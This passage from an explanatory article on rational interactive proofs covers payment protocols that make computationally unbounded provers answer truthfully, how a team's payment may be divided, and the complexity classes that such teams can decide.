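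The gap determines how large a budget the verifier needs to get a reliable answer. Suppose the computation costs the team $5 in electricity and a wrong answer reduces its payment by one thousandth of the verifier's budget. A team that would answer wrongly without the computation will still skip it unless the budget exceeds $5,000. If the loss is one part in 10^60, no real budget is large enough.

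### A flat fee for "no"

Chen and colleagues' simplest protocol works for any problem in NEXP and uses an MIP protocol as a component:

1. P1 sends the answer bit.
2. If it is "no", the verifier pays the team 1/2 and stops.
3. If it is "yes", the provers have to prove it in the MIP protocol. The verifier pays 1 if it accepts the proof and 0 if it rejects.

In an MIP protocol where the verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true claim and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, the average payments are as follows.

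| True answer | Team says "yes" | Team says "no" | Loss from the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No | at most 1/3 | 1/2 | at least 1/6 |

In both rows, the provers earn more by giving the true answer. A wrong answer loses them at least 1/6 however long the question is, so the utility gap is constant. If the MIP verifier accepts true claims only with probability 2/3, provers who honestly answer "yes" still earn at least 2/3, and the smaller of the two losses is at least 1/6.

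Any fee between 1/3 and 1 would work in place of 1/2, and a fee of 2/3 would make both losses at least 1/3. The verifier can also repeat the MIP until the chance of accepting a false proof is negligible. With a fee of 1/2, a false "yes" then costs the provers almost 1/2 as well.

The verifier accepts a "no" without evidence because a team that could have proved "yes" would have doubled its pay by doing so. The same protocol with the answer bit flipped works for coNEXP, so a jointly paid team can settle every problem in NEXP or coNEXP.

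However, the inference depends on the provers being able to find a perfect table if one exists. If they fail to find it, their best course is to say "no" and collect 1/2, so the verifier cannot distinguish "there is no such table" from "we did not find one". The model excludes this case by giving the provers unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues remark that the provers essentially need only enough power to settle the question, but that is already a great deal for a NEXP problem.

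The team must also care only about its average payment. When the true answer is "no", a lying team may have up to a 1/3 chance of earning 1, twice the honest fee, and a team willing to gamble might take that chance. The verifier can make the bet less attractive by repeating the MIP proof, but this takes more work.

### When payments can replace proofs

The flat-fee protocol turns a classical proof into a payment. In 2018 Chen and colleagues also worked out when a verifier can do the reverse. Suppose that all payments lie between 0 and 1 and the verifier owes the team 0.7. It can toss coins to pay 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise. The average payment stays the same apart from a rounding error, which at worst halves the loss from a wrong answer. The verifier can then treat a payment of 1 as accepting the team's claim and 0 as rejecting it, so the average payment is the probability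 of acceptance. For any one question, the utility gap becomes the difference between the chance that the verifier accepts the true claim and the highest chance that it accepts the false one.

This is not enough for an MIP protocol, whose verifier must be more likely to accept on every "yes" question than on any "no" question. Chen and colleagues proved that the conversion works if the highest average payment on each "yes" question of length n exceeds the highest on each "no" question by at least 1/γ(n), for some polynomial γ. The verifier then ignores the answer bit, checks only whether the payment was 1, and repeats the protocol until it can reliably distinguish the two kinds of question.

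The flat-fee protocol for NEXP meets this condition, since an honest team earns 1 on "yes" questions and 1/2 on "no" questions. The flipped version for coNEXP fails it, since the honest team earns 1/2 for "yes" and 1 for "no". A rational team's payment for the right answer may be high or low, and the payment alone need not reveal what that answer was.

### Paying for a forecast

The flat-fee protocol uses the full construction behind MIP = NEXP, which requires a lot of computation from the verifier, though still only polynomial time. Chen and colleagues therefore designed another protocol that works directly on Oracle-3SAT. It relies on Brier's formula for paying weather forecasters, which Azar and Micali had used to pay a single prover for counting.

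In Oracle-3SAT, the table A has 2^s bits and must pass 2^(r+3s) checks. Each check is a string w = (z, b1, b2, b3), where z has r bits and each b is the s-bit address of one entry. The table passes a check if the formula B is true for w and the bits A(b1), A(b2) and A(b3). With s = 3 and r = 1, the table has 8 entries and there are 2^10 = 1,024 checks, so a laptop could try all 256 tables.

The verifier pays the provers for forecasting how likely their table is to pass a random check. Azar and Micali's verifier could observe the outcome itself by testing a formula on a random setting of its variables. Here the outcome depends on bits that only the provers have, so the verifier has to ask them for it, and it uses P2 to keep P1 honest about the answer.

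1. P1 sends the answer bit c and a whole number a, the number of checks that the team's table passes.
2. If P1 says "yes" but a is below 2^(r+3s), or says "no" although a equals 2^(r+3s), the verifier fines the team 1 and stops.
3. Otherwise the verifier draws two random checks, w = (z, b1, b2, b3) and w′ = (z′, b4, b5, b6), and a random number k from 1 to 6. It sends all six addresses to P1 and only the address b_k to P2.
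4. P1 replies with six bits and P2 with one.
5. If the two provers give different bits for b_k, the verifier fines the team 1.
6. If they agree but w fails, the verifier pays nothing.
7. If w passes, the verifier takes a/2^(r+3s) as the forecast and the result of w′ as the weather. It computes Brier's score, adds 2, divides by 11 and pays the result.

Suppose the best table in the small example passes 768 of the 1,024 checks. The team says "no" and reports 768, a forecast of 0.75. If w fails, the team gets nothing. If w passes, the team gets (1.5 − 0.625 + 1)/11, or about 0.170, when w′ also passes, and (0.5 − 0.625 + 1)/11, or about 0.080, when w′ fails.

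### How one question commits a prover

The verifier could not trust P1 alone with the six bits. Suppose a check of entries 1, 3 and 5 passes only if entry 5 is 1, and a check of entries 2, 5 and 7 passes only if entry 5 is 0. No table passes both, but P1 sees all the addresses of a check together, so it could tell which of the two it faced and send the bit that check required.

P2 cannot do this, because in the whole protocol it receives one address and sends one bit. Its reply can depend only on that address and on the plan it made with P1, so the plan defines a table A′ with one bit for each of the 2^s possible addresses. The team has fixed all of A′ before the verifier flips a coin, although the verifier will see only one entry of it from P2. Fortnow and colleagues had relied on the same kind of commitment from unpaid provers. If the verifier asked P2 another question, the reply could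 depend on the earlier address, and the team would no longer be committed to a single table.

The fine makes P1 follow A′ as well. If even one of P1's six bits differs from A′, the verifier picks that address for P2 with probability at least 1/6 and fines the team 1. Otherwise the team gets at most 2/11, the highest possible value of the payment in step 7. Its average is therefore at most

−1/6 + (5/6)(2/11) = −1/66,

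whereas a team that answers from A′ never receives less than 0. This also explains the odd divisor. With 10 in place of 11, the fine and the possible gain would cancel exactly, so 11 is the smallest whole number that makes every inconsistency a losing bet.

Unpaid provers risk only rejection, so the verifier of Babai and colleagues has to repeat its cross-check with the second prover, P2, many times. A verifier that pays the provers asks P2 only once. It will often miss an inconsistency, but a team that maximises its average payment will not risk one.

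### Why the best table pays best

Once both provers answer from A′, only the choice of table and the reported count remain. Let d be the share of checks that A′ passes. The verifier draws w and w′ independently, so w passes with probability d, and w′ then passes with probability d as well. Under Brier's formula the team earns most by reporting the true share, which gives an average score of −2d(1 − d). The verifier adds 2, divides by 11, and pays only if w has passed, so the average payment is

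d(2 − 2d(1 − d))/11 = d(2d² − 2d + 2)/11.

The slope of this expression is (6d² − 4d + 2)/11, which is positive for every d because 6d² − 4d + 2 equals 6(d − 1/3)² + 4/3, so a table that passes more checks always earns more. The team therefore chooses a table that passes as many checks as possible and reports the count correctly. Step 2 then forces it to say "yes" if the table passes every check and "no" otherwise.

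| Share of checks the table passes | True count, no check on w | True count, full protocol | False or true claim that all pass, full protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.182 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.148 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.136 | 0.068 | 0.045 |
| 0.75 | 0.148 | 0.111 | 0.102 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

The column without the check on w shows why the check is needed. Brier's formula pays most for events that are easy to predict, and "every check fails" is as easy to predict as "every check passes". A forecaster who could choose the town would choose one where it always rains or one where it never does. Without the check on w, a team that had a perfect table could instead use one that fails everywhere, truthfully report a count of zero, answer "no" and still collect the top payment. With the check, the verifier pays only when w passes, so such a table earns nothing. According to Chen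 and colleagues, earlier uses of scoring rules all paid an expert for the truth about a fixed probability. In their protocol, the expert also determines the true probability by choosing the table.

### How little a lie can cost

The correct answer always earns the team the highest average payment, but the margin can be extremely small. Suppose that a perfect table exists and the team wants to say "no" while losing as little as possible. It keeps the perfect table and reports a count that is one too low. With e = 2^−(r+3s), its forecast is 1 − e instead of 1, and the average payment falls from 2/11 to (2 − 2e²)/11, a loss of 2e²/11. In the small example with 1,024 checks, the loss is about 1.7 in ten million, so if one unit of payment were a million dollars, the lie would cost the team 17 cents. With r + 3s = 100, the loss is about 10^−61. If the team instead used a table that fails one check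 and reported the count truthfully, it would lose about 4e/11, or some 2,000 times as much in the small example.

A false "yes" can be almost as cheap. If the best table passes a share d of the checks and the team claims that it passes them all, the average payment is 2d²/11. The loss compared with an honest "no" is

2d(1 − d)²/11,

which is 0.0085 for d = 0.75 but only about 2e²/11 if the best table fails a single check.

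The same expression is zero when d = 0, which leaves a gap in Chen and colleagues' proof. If no table passes even one check, then w always fails, the verifier pays nothing whatever the team has claimed, and a false "yes" earns as much as a true "no". On such formulas the protocol does not meet the definition of an MRIP protocol. An easy repair is to add one bit to z and let every check pass when that bit is 1. Every table then passes at least half the checks, and still only a perfect table passes all of them. The gap does not affect the claim that jointly paid teams can handle all of NEXP, because that follows independently from the flat-fee protocol.

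The forecast protocol gives the provers only a weak incentive, but it requires very little work from the verifier. For a table with 2^200 entries and r = 100, the whole conversation takes about 2,100 bits. The verifier evaluates the formula B twice, compares one pair of bits and does a few arithmetic operations on numbers about 700 bits long. For any other NEXP problem, it must first translate the question into Oracle-3SAT, as it must in the usual MIP protocols. Chen and colleagues left open whether some protocol for NEXP can require this little work from the verifier and still have a constant or polynomial utility gap.

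## How the team's payment may be divided

The verifier in the 2016 model calculates one payment for the whole team. Chen and colleagues allow any division that the provers or the verifier fix in advance, as long as it does not depend on the messages, the coin flips or the total payment. For example, the provers can divide the money by how much work each of them does, the verifier can favour those with a good reputation, or one prover can take half while the others split the rest. Prover i gets a share γ_i of the total, and the shares add up to 1. The shares may depend on the question x, because everyone knows x before choosing a plan.

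### Fixed shares

The proof that such a division does no harm takes two lines:

Since γ_i is a constant, prover i's average pay under a plan s is E[γ_i R] = γ_i E[R] = γ_i u(s), where u(s) is the team's average payment. If γ_i > 0, the plans that maximize prover i's average pay are exactly those that maximize the team's.

Every prover therefore ranks the complete plans in the same order as the team does. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, described the same arrangement for a firm whose employees each receive a salary plus a fixed positive fraction of the profit. The salary does not change the ranking because it is the same under every plan.

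The second line fails when a prover's share is zero. That prover earns nothing under any plan, so it has no reason to prefer the team's best plan. Chen and colleagues require only that the shares add up to 1, which allows a share of zero, so their claim that each prover wants what the team wants needs the extra condition that every share is positive. In their forecast protocol, for instance, the second prover's single bit keeps the first prover to one table. If the second prover's share is zero, it loses no money by sending the wrong bit.

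A small share is enough in theory, but it gives a prover only a small incentive. For example, the flat-fee protocol pays 1/2 for "no" and 1 for a proven "yes". If the true answer is "no" and the provers have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, they receive 0.45 and 0.05 for answering correctly.

| | Whole team | Share 0.9 | Share 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True "no" | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| False "yes", at most | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.033 |
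| Loss from lying, at least | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.017 |

The utility gap measures only the first column. If a hundred provers divided the payment equally, a lie that cost the team a sixth of the budget would cost each prover only 1/600 of it.

### Shares that depend on the conversation

To see why the division has to be fixed, suppose that in the same protocol the first prover gets the whole payment after a "no" and nothing after a "yes". (This example and its variations are illustrations, not results from the literature.) When the true answer is "yes", the first prover earns 1/2 by saying "no" and nothing by saying "yes", so it says "no". It also says "no" when that is the right answer, so the verifier learns nothing, even though the total payment still rewards the truth exactly as before.

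Even a division that depends only on the amount paid can leave a prover with no financial incentive to tell the truth. Suppose the first prover gets the first 0.5 of any payment and the second prover gets the rest. On a question whose answer is "yes", the first prover then earns 0.5 whether or not it tells the truth.

Some divisions that break the rule are harmless. Let the first prover's share be a after "yes" and b after "no", and suppose the provers argue for a "yes" as well as they can. On a "yes" question, the first prover earns a on average by answering "yes" and b/2 by answering "no". On a "no" question, it earns at most a/3 by answering "yes" and b/2 by answering "no". It is therefore honest on both if a lies between b/2 and 3b/2. With b = 0.5, any a between 0.25 and 0.75 will do. These limits depend on the payments in this particular protocol, whereas fixed shares are safe in every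 MRIP protocol. Dividing the payment by a lottery unrelated to the protocol is also safe, because a prover who maximises its average pay cares only about its average share. This argument does not cover a lottery that uses the verifier's own coins, since they also determine the questions and hence the payment.

The verifier may not know enough to pay each prover for its own performance, though that might seem fairer. When two provers send different bits for the same entry of a table, the verifier knows that one of them has departed from the plan, but not which one. An employer has a similar problem under what Groves calls the paid-worker scheme. Employees get their wage if they make the right decision and nothing otherwise, so the employer must know what the right decision was. With profit-sharing, the employer needs to know only the total profit, but when one employee makes a mistake, all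 of them lose in proportion to their shares.

### Plans that no prover can improve alone

The two-line proof compares complete plans for the whole team. Chen and colleagues assume that the provers choose the best plan together before the protocol starts. Without that assumption, fixed shares of the payment do not guarantee the right answer.

In the flat-fee protocol, suppose the correct answer is "yes" but the second prover plans to send gibberish if the verifier asks it anything. If the first prover says "yes", the proof fails and the team gets 0, so the first prover says "no" and the team gets 1/2. Switching to good answers would not help the second prover, because the verifier asks no questions after a "no". However the payment is divided, neither prover can gain by changing its plan alone, although both would double their pay by changing together.

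Game theorists call such a plan a Nash equilibrium, and for a team with a common goal they also speak of person-by-person optimality. As Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025), in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals*, explain, the best plan for a team is always a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium need not be the best plan. For some teams the two coincide, under conditions such as convexity, which here would mean that a plan halfway between two others earns at least the average of what they earn. The flat-fee protocol does not meet this condition. If the first prover says "yes" with probability t and the second independently gives good answers with probability t, the average payment is

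(1 − t)/2 + t².

The payment is 0.5 at t = 0, 0.4375 at t = 0.25, 0.5 again at t = 0.5, and 1 at t = 1. Two provers who moved gradually towards the better plan would therefore be paid less at first.

The first prover will say "yes" only if it thinks the second is more than 50% likely to cooperate. The verifier can lower that threshold by paying less for "no". If the fee for "no" is 0.1 and the proof is repeated until a false one succeeds at most 1% of the time, a 10% chance of cooperation is enough. However, a false "yes" then costs the team only 0.09 of the budget. The first prover also still says "no" if it is certain that the second will send gibberish.

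The provers can solve this problem by agreeing on a best plan beforehand, and nobody has to enforce the agreement. Each prover's pay is γ_i u(s), so a prover could raise its pay by leaving the plan only if doing so raised u(s), which is already at its maximum. Settling on the same plan would be hard for workers on Mechanical Turk, but provers with unlimited computing power could follow a convention instead. Chen and colleagues suggest that a team with several perfect tables to choose from take the first in lexicographical (dictionary) order. Provers who knew this convention would choose the same table without having to agree on it beforehand.

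Assuming that the provers choose jointly treats the team as one agent. Decision theory normally takes each person to act on their own preferences, but *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) discusses a small literature in which a team can itself be the agent that chooses. The successor model, in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017), drops the assumption of joint choice. In its basic protocol, two provers always receive equal payments and so have the same interests, yet the proof needs a stricter notion than Nash equilibrium to exclude bad plans of this kind.

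### A small share when work is costly

Economists disagree about small shares because they make different assumptions about effort. In the theory of teams that Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed, a team is a group of decision-makers "with common interests and beliefs" who control different decisions and may have different information (Radner 2018). According to Pratt and Zeckhauser, a central authority works out what each member of such a team should do with its information, and the members cooperate voluntarily because they want the same thing. On this view, a prover that receives a thousandth of the payment is as reliable as one that receives nine tenths. Groves reaches the same result for profit shares, though he remarks in a footnote that one might expect a larger share to motivate people more. He sets this aside because economic theory generally assumes that people will act to gain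 even an extra penny.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams whose members dislike effort and can therefore gain by leaving the work to others. He showed that if everyone can see the team's total output but not who did how much, and the members divide the whole output among themselves, no rule for dividing it makes the efficient amount of effort a Nash equilibrium. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof of this result.

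At the efficient level of effort, if one member works slightly less, the effort it saves is worth as much as the output the team loses. To deter this, the rule has to reduce that member's pay by the whole loss. Since nobody knows who worked less, it has to reduce everyone's pay by that much, so for n members the reductions total n times the lost output. A rule that always divides exactly what the team produces cannot do this, because it reduces total pay by the lost output only once.

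The same thing can happen to provers. Suppose the budget in the flat-fee protocol is $100 and there is a 40% chance that a perfect table exists. Before the protocol starts, each of two provers can search its own half of the possible tables at a cost of $6 and tell the other what it finds. Each search has a 20% chance of finding the table, which would raise the team's payment from $50 to $100, so it is worth $10 to the team on average. With equal shares, the prover who does the search gets only $5 of that, which is less than the $6 cost, so neither prover searches. The team always says "no" and is wrong 40% of the time. If both had searched, the team would have gained $20 on average for $12 of work.

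Border shows that the problem disappears if the members may receive less than they produce. The rule can give each member a bonus larger than the cost of its effort, but only if the output reaches the efficient level. Otherwise nobody is paid, so a member that slacks loses its whole bonus. Someone outside the team has to keep the money the members do not get, which Holmstrom sees as a new role for the principal, the person who employs the team.

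The provers' shares add up to 1, but the verifier sets the payment being shared and keeps the rest of the budget when a proof fails. Holmstrom's result therefore does not prevent it from motivating every prover. It can do so by raising the budget, and the amount needed depends on the smallest share. In the example, a prover gains by searching if a tenth of the budget, multiplied by its share, exceeds $6. With equal shares, the budget must be above $120. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the second prover searches only if the budget is above $600. A prover with costly work and a small share thus determines the budget for everyone, which is a good reason to divide the money by work, as Chen and colleagues allow. In their 2018 paper, they say that the payment has to cover the providers' computing costs, but each prover compares its own costs only with its own share of the team's loss.

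These calculations assume that provers care only about their average payment. According to *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987), allowing total pay to be less than the output does not in general produce efficient effort when the members dislike risk. Rasmusen also studies a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a bad outcome. This contract would break the fixed-share rule, since its shares depend on the result.

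### Payments between provers

With fixed shares, the provers have nothing to gain from private deals about the answer. A wrong answer lowers the total payment, and payments between provers do not change that total, so they cannot compensate every prover for the loss. An outsider could still offer a bribe, and would need to bribe only the first prover, because the verifier outputs that prover's answer bit. In the case above where the true answer is "no" and the budget is $100, a first prover with a share of 0.9 loses at least $15 by saying "yes", but with a share of 0.1 it may lose as little as $1.67. The verifier therefore has a reason to give a large share to the prover who sends the answer bit.

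Deals between provers can repair a bad division. Under the earlier rule, the first prover gets the whole payment after "no" and the second gets it after "yes". When the true answer is "yes", the second prover can promise the first 0.75 of the payment of 1. The first then earns 0.75 instead of 0.5, the second earns 0.25 instead of nothing, and the verifier gets the right answer. When the true answer is "no", the second prover cannot offer the first enough to lie, because a false "yes" pays at most 1/3 on average and the first can earn 1/2 by telling the truth.

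This is an instance of the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain freely will agree on whatever gives them the largest total, however the rules first divide it. The theorem applies here only if the promise is binding and the second prover is able to pay. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) studies agents who share information that their principal lacks and who can collude, but whose liability is limited. In that setting the Coase theorem fails, and the way the principal divides the money matters.

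When the verifier pays provers separately to check on each other, private deals between them can do harm. The 2017 paper by Chen and colleagues gives a protocol for deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The first prover gets $1 for saying "no". If it says "yes", it must send a colouring, and the second prover gets $1 for approving it or $2 for pointing out a mistake. The first prover gets $2 if the second approves and nothing if the second finds a mistake.

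Suppose that no valid colouring exists. The first prover says "no" and earns $1, because the second would expose any false colouring. The second is assumed to earn nothing in this case. If the first instead sent a false colouring and the second approved it, the first would get $2 and the second $1. A side payment of 50 cents from the first to the second would then leave each with $1.50 and the verifier with the wrong answer. But the second would do better to break the deal and collect $2 for exposing the false colouring. Without a binding contract, the first would have to offer more than $1 to prevent this, which would leave it with less than the $1 it gets for telling the truth.

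## What a jointly paid team can prove: the exact classes

With fixed shares, a team that plans together cares only about its total payment, so what a verifier can learn from it depends on how the verifier calculates that total. Chen and colleagues worked out exactly which problems such a team can settle for constant, polynomial and exponential utility gaps:

O(1)-MRIP = P^||NEXP[O(1)]

poly(n)-MRIP = P^||NEXP

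MRIP = EXP^||NP

MRIP needs no prefix in the last line because every MRIP protocol has at least an exponential gap. If a wrong answer must lose the team a constant fraction of the budget, the verifier can decide exactly the problems that a polynomial-time machine can solve with a constant number of queries to a NEXP oracle. If the loss may shrink polynomially with the length of the input, the machine may make polynomially many queries. If the loss may shrink exponentially, the machine may run for exponential time and send exponentially long queries to an NP oracle. The queries are non-adaptive in all three cases.

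The theorems for constant and polynomial gaps are special cases of one rule, a(n)-MRIP = P^||NEXP[a(n)], which also holds for gaps in between, such as log n or √n. Roughly, if a lie costs the team a hundredth of the budget, the verifier can make about a hundred queries to a NEXP oracle.

### Where the classes stand

| Class | Proof system with exactly this power |
|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover, paid or unpaid |
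| EXP | Two opponents who remember their exchanges |
| NEXP | Isolated provers without payment (MIP) |
| P^\|\|NEXP[O(1)] | A jointly paid team with a constant gap |
| P^\|\|NEXP | A jointly paid team with a polynomial gap |
| EXP^\|\|NP | A jointly paid team with an exponential gap |

Each class contains those above it. With one query, a machine can solve any problem in NEXP or, by reversing the oracle's answer, in coNEXP, so even with a constant gap a team can decide problems believed to be outside MIP. With two queries, the machine can also decide, for example, whether one Oracle-3SAT formula has a perfect table (one that passes every check) and another has none.

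No one has proved that any two classes in the table differ, not even PSPACE and EXP^||NP. If NEXP equalled PSPACE, a machine with polynomial memory could answer all the oracle queries itself, and all six classes would be equal. But every class from EXP downwards in the table is known to contain problems outside P, so a paid team can solve some problems that the verifier provably cannot solve alone.

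Theorists believe that all these classes differ. Malizia (2024), in *Hausdorff Reductions and the Exponential Hierarchies*, conjectures that P^||NEXP is smaller than P^NEXP, the class with polynomially many adaptive queries. Malizia also gives a uniform proof of the older result that P^NEXP equals EXP^||NP. If the conjecture holds, a team can therefore settle more problems when the gap may be exponential than when it must be polynomial.

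Proving this would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, then NEXP would equal EXP, and every class in the table from EXP downwards would collapse to EXP. In November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but P versus NP itself still needs new methods, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

Two questions show how P^||NEXP and P^NEXP differ. Both concern an Oracle-3SAT formula with n added switches that affect its checks, so that a perfect table exists for only some settings of the switches. The first question is whether the largest number of switches that can be on while a perfect table exists is odd. A machine can find that number with n parallel queries, one for each k from 1 to n, asking whether at least k switches can be on. For the second question, the switches are ranked by importance, and each is turned on in order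 if a perfect table would still exist. The question is whether the last switch ends up on. The obvious method needs n adaptive queries, because each query depends on which switches are already on. Malizia proves that questions of these two kinds are among the hardest in P^||NEXP and P^NEXP respectively.

### Paying the average

Suppose a machine M solves a problem with *a* queries to a NEXP oracle, all written before any is answered. The verifier can do everything M does except answer the queries, so it gets the answers from the team through the flat-fee protocol, which pays 1/2 for "no" and 1 for a proven "yes".

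1. P1 sends the answer bit c for the original question.
2. The verifier runs M until M has written its queries, and translates each into an Oracle-3SAT formula.
3. For each formula, the verifier runs the flat-fee protocol with the team and notes the answer and the payment.
4. The verifier gives the answers to M and lets it finish. If M's output differs from c, the verifier fines the team 1. Otherwise it pays the average of the a payments.

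A truthful team earns at least 1/2. If a team sends the wrong c and its answers to the queries contradict c, it pays the fine and earns at least 3/2 less than a truthful team. To avoid the fine, it has to answer at least one query wrongly. That costs it at least 1/6 on that query, which lowers its average payment by at least 1/(6a). It cannot make up the loss on the other queries, because truthful answers already earn the most there.

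For example, suppose the question is whether an odd number of three formulas have perfect tables, and only the first has one. A truthful team earns (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 2/3. To make the number look even, the team can claim that the second also has one. Its false proof succeeds with probability at most 1/3, so the team earns at most (1 + 1/3 + 1/2)/3 = 11/18, which is 1/18 less. Malizia proves that this question, for lists of any length, is also among the hardest in P^||NEXP.

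The verifier can raise the loss from 1/(6a) to almost 1/(2a) by repeating each MIP proof. No payment rule can keep the loss constant as the list of queries grows unless P^||NEXP = P^||NEXP[O(1)].

### Why the queries must be fixed in advance

If M can choose a query based on an earlier answer, a team can gain by lying. Suppose M first asks whether formula A has a perfect table. If the answer is yes, it asks about formula B, and if not, about formula C. It then outputs the second answer. Suppose B has a perfect table but A and C do not, so the correct output is "no". The payments, before averaging, are as follows.

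| | Payment for A | Next query | Payment for it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team tells the truth | 1/2 for "no" | C | 1/2 for "no" | 1 |
| Team lies about A | up to 1/3 for a false "yes" | B | 1 for a true "yes" | up to 4/3 |

By lying about A, the team gets an easier and better-paid question, and the verifier ends with the wrong output.

Stronger proofs or a different fee would not remove the problem. Suppose that false proofs never succeed and that the fee for "no" is f. If A and C have perfect tables and B has none, a truthful team earns 1 for A and f for B. A team that denies that A has a table earns f, and then earns 1 for C. Both teams receive 1 + f, so the lying team does as well as the truthful one whatever the fee. Chen and colleagues give the same general explanation in their 2017 paper, that cooperating provers may answer some adaptive queries wrongly to gain on later ones.

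The verifier can prevent this by paying more for the earlier answers, much as Azar and Micali did with their single prover. Suppose each answer is worth five times as much as the next. In the table's example, a truthful team then earns 5/2 + 1/2 = 3, while a team that lies about A earns at most 5/3 + 1 = 8/3. In general, a wrong answer to a query of weight w costs the team at least w/6. The weights of all later queries add up to less than w/4, and the team can gain at most half of each, so it gains less than w/8 and earns the most by telling the truth at every step.

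A jointly paid team can thus handle adaptive queries too, which places P^NEXP inside MRIP, but the incentive to answer correctly shrinks quickly as the number of queries grows. If M makes a hundred adaptive queries, a wrong answer to the last one costs the team only about 10^−70 of the budget. If M makes only log₂ n of them, the last weight is on the order of n^−2.3, so the gap is still polynomial. This agrees with another equality in Malizia's paper, that P^||NEXP equals P^NEXP with a logarithmic number of adaptive queries.

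### From payments back to queries

To prove the upper bound on a team's power, Chen and colleagues replace the provers with an oracle. Given a protocol in which a wrong answer costs the provers more than 1/a, a machine must find the answer bit that the best-paid plan sends. A plan is exponentially long, but a NEXP machine can guess one, run the protocol for every possible sequence of the verifier's coin flips, and compute the average payment. It can therefore confirm that some plan earns a given amount, but it can't confirm by guessing that no plan earns more, because that requires ruling out all the others.

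The machine gets this information from the oracle's negative answers. It cuts the range of payments from −1 to 1 into 4a intervals of width 1/(2a) and sends the oracle two queries about each:

- Does some plan have an average payment in this interval?
- Does some plan with an average payment in this interval send the answer bit "yes"?

The highest interval that contains a plan must contain the best plan. The machine outputs the oracle's reply about the answer bit for that interval.

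For a = 6, there are 24 intervals of width 1/12, and the machine writes out 48 queries. Suppose the true answer is "no", the best plan earns 0.5, and the best plan with a false "yes" earns 0.32. The relevant replies are:

| Average payment | Does any plan earn this? | Does any plan that says "yes" earn this? |
|---|---|---|
| 7/12 to 1 (five intervals) | No | No |
| 6/12 to 7/12 | Yes | No |
| 3/12 to 4/12 | Yes | Yes |

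The highest occupied interval runs from 6/12 to 7/12. No plan in it gives the answer "yes", so the machine outputs "no", even though a plan in a lower interval gives a false "yes". The method is always correct because a plan with the wrong answer earns at least 1/6 less than the best plan, and the earnings of two plans in the same interval differ by at most 1/12.

Chen and colleagues chose narrower intervals than they needed. Intervals of width 1/a would also keep plans with wrong answers out of the top interval, so for a = 6 the machine could use 24 queries instead of 48. The difference doesn't affect the theorem, which ignores constant factors. Turning the 48 queries back into a protocol by the averaging method would reduce the cost of a wrong answer from 1/6 to 1/288.

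The same search works when the gap is exponential, but it needs exponentially many intervals. Suppose all payments are multiples of 2^−10 and the verifier flips 30 coins. Every average payment is then a multiple of 2^−40, so intervals of width 2^−41 separate any two different averages. There are 2^42 such intervals, or about 4.4 trillion. An exponential-time machine can write two queries about each, and every query is short because it contains only the question x, the interval's number and a label for which of the two queries it is. MRIP therefore lies inside EXP^||poly-NEXP, the class of problems that an exponential-time machine can solve with non-adaptive queries of polynomial length to a NEXP oracle.

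A polynomial-time machine with adaptive queries can run a binary search over the same intervals. In the example, it finds the highest payment with 42 queries of the form "Does some plan earn at least this much?" and then asks whether the provers answer "yes" under some plan with that payment. MRIP is therefore contained in P^NEXP. The weighted payments above give the reverse containment, so the two classes are equal.

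### Checking one gate of a huge circuit

Chen and colleagues reached EXP^||NP by a different route, through circuits. For any problem in EXP, there is a circuit with exponentially many AND, OR and NOT gates that computes the answer, and its layout is so regular that a polynomial-time machine can work out the type and connections of any gate from its number. The verifier cannot evaluate such a circuit, but it can check a single gate:

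1. P1 sends the answer bit c.
2. The verifier picks one of the g gates at random and asks P1 for its type, its connections, its value and the values of its inputs.
3. The verifier picks either the gate itself or one of its inputs at random, and asks P2 for its value.
4. The verifier pays 1 if everything fits and 0 if anything does not. P1 must have described the gate correctly, the gate's value must follow from its inputs, and the two provers must agree. If the gate belongs to the circuit's input, its value must match x, and if it is the output gate, its value must be c.

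As in the forecast protocol, P2 answers only one question, so the team is committed to a table, here with a value for every gate. If the table is correct and P1 follows it, the team always gets 1. If c is wrong, either the table contains an error or P1 departs from it. In both cases, the check fails with probability at least 1/3 on at least one gate, so the team earns at most 1 − 1/(3g) on average.

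A team can lie at about this price by using a table that is correct except at the output gate. If the verifier picks that gate, P1 misreports one of the gate's two inputs to make them consistent with the output, and the verifier notices only if it asks P2 about that input. With 2^40 gates, or about a trillion, the lie costs the team 3 × 10^−13 of its payment.

Because NEXP contains EXP, the flat-fee protocol can decide the same problems with a constant gap. Gate checking becomes useful when a machine makes exponentially many queries, because the verifier can't get the answers one by one or run the machine to find out what the queries are.

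### Payments for a circuit with oracle gates

Suppose an exponential-time machine makes q queries of p bits each, where q may be exponential and p is polynomial. Chen and colleagues turn the computation into a circuit with three levels. The lowest level computes all the queries from x. The middle level has one oracle gate for each query, which takes the p bits of a formula as its inputs and outputs 1 if the formula has a perfect table. The top level computes the final answer from x and the outputs of the oracle gates. Because the queries are non-adaptive, no gate in the lowest level depends on an oracle gate's output.

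The verifier picks a random gate from the whole circuit and questions P1 and P2 as before. If the gate is an oracle gate, P1 must also send the whole formula, and the verifier then runs the flat-fee protocol on that formula with two more provers, P3 and P4. Two provers would be enough for the whole protocol, but the proof is easier to follow with four. The payments depend on p, and the last column gives them for p = 9, which is far shorter than a real query but keeps the numbers simple.

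| What the verifier finds | Payment | If p = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 describes the gate wrongly or disagrees with P2 | −1 | −1 |
| An ordinary gate has a value that does not follow from its inputs | −1/(p+1) | −0.1 |
| An ordinary gate has the right value | 1/(p+1) | 0.1 |
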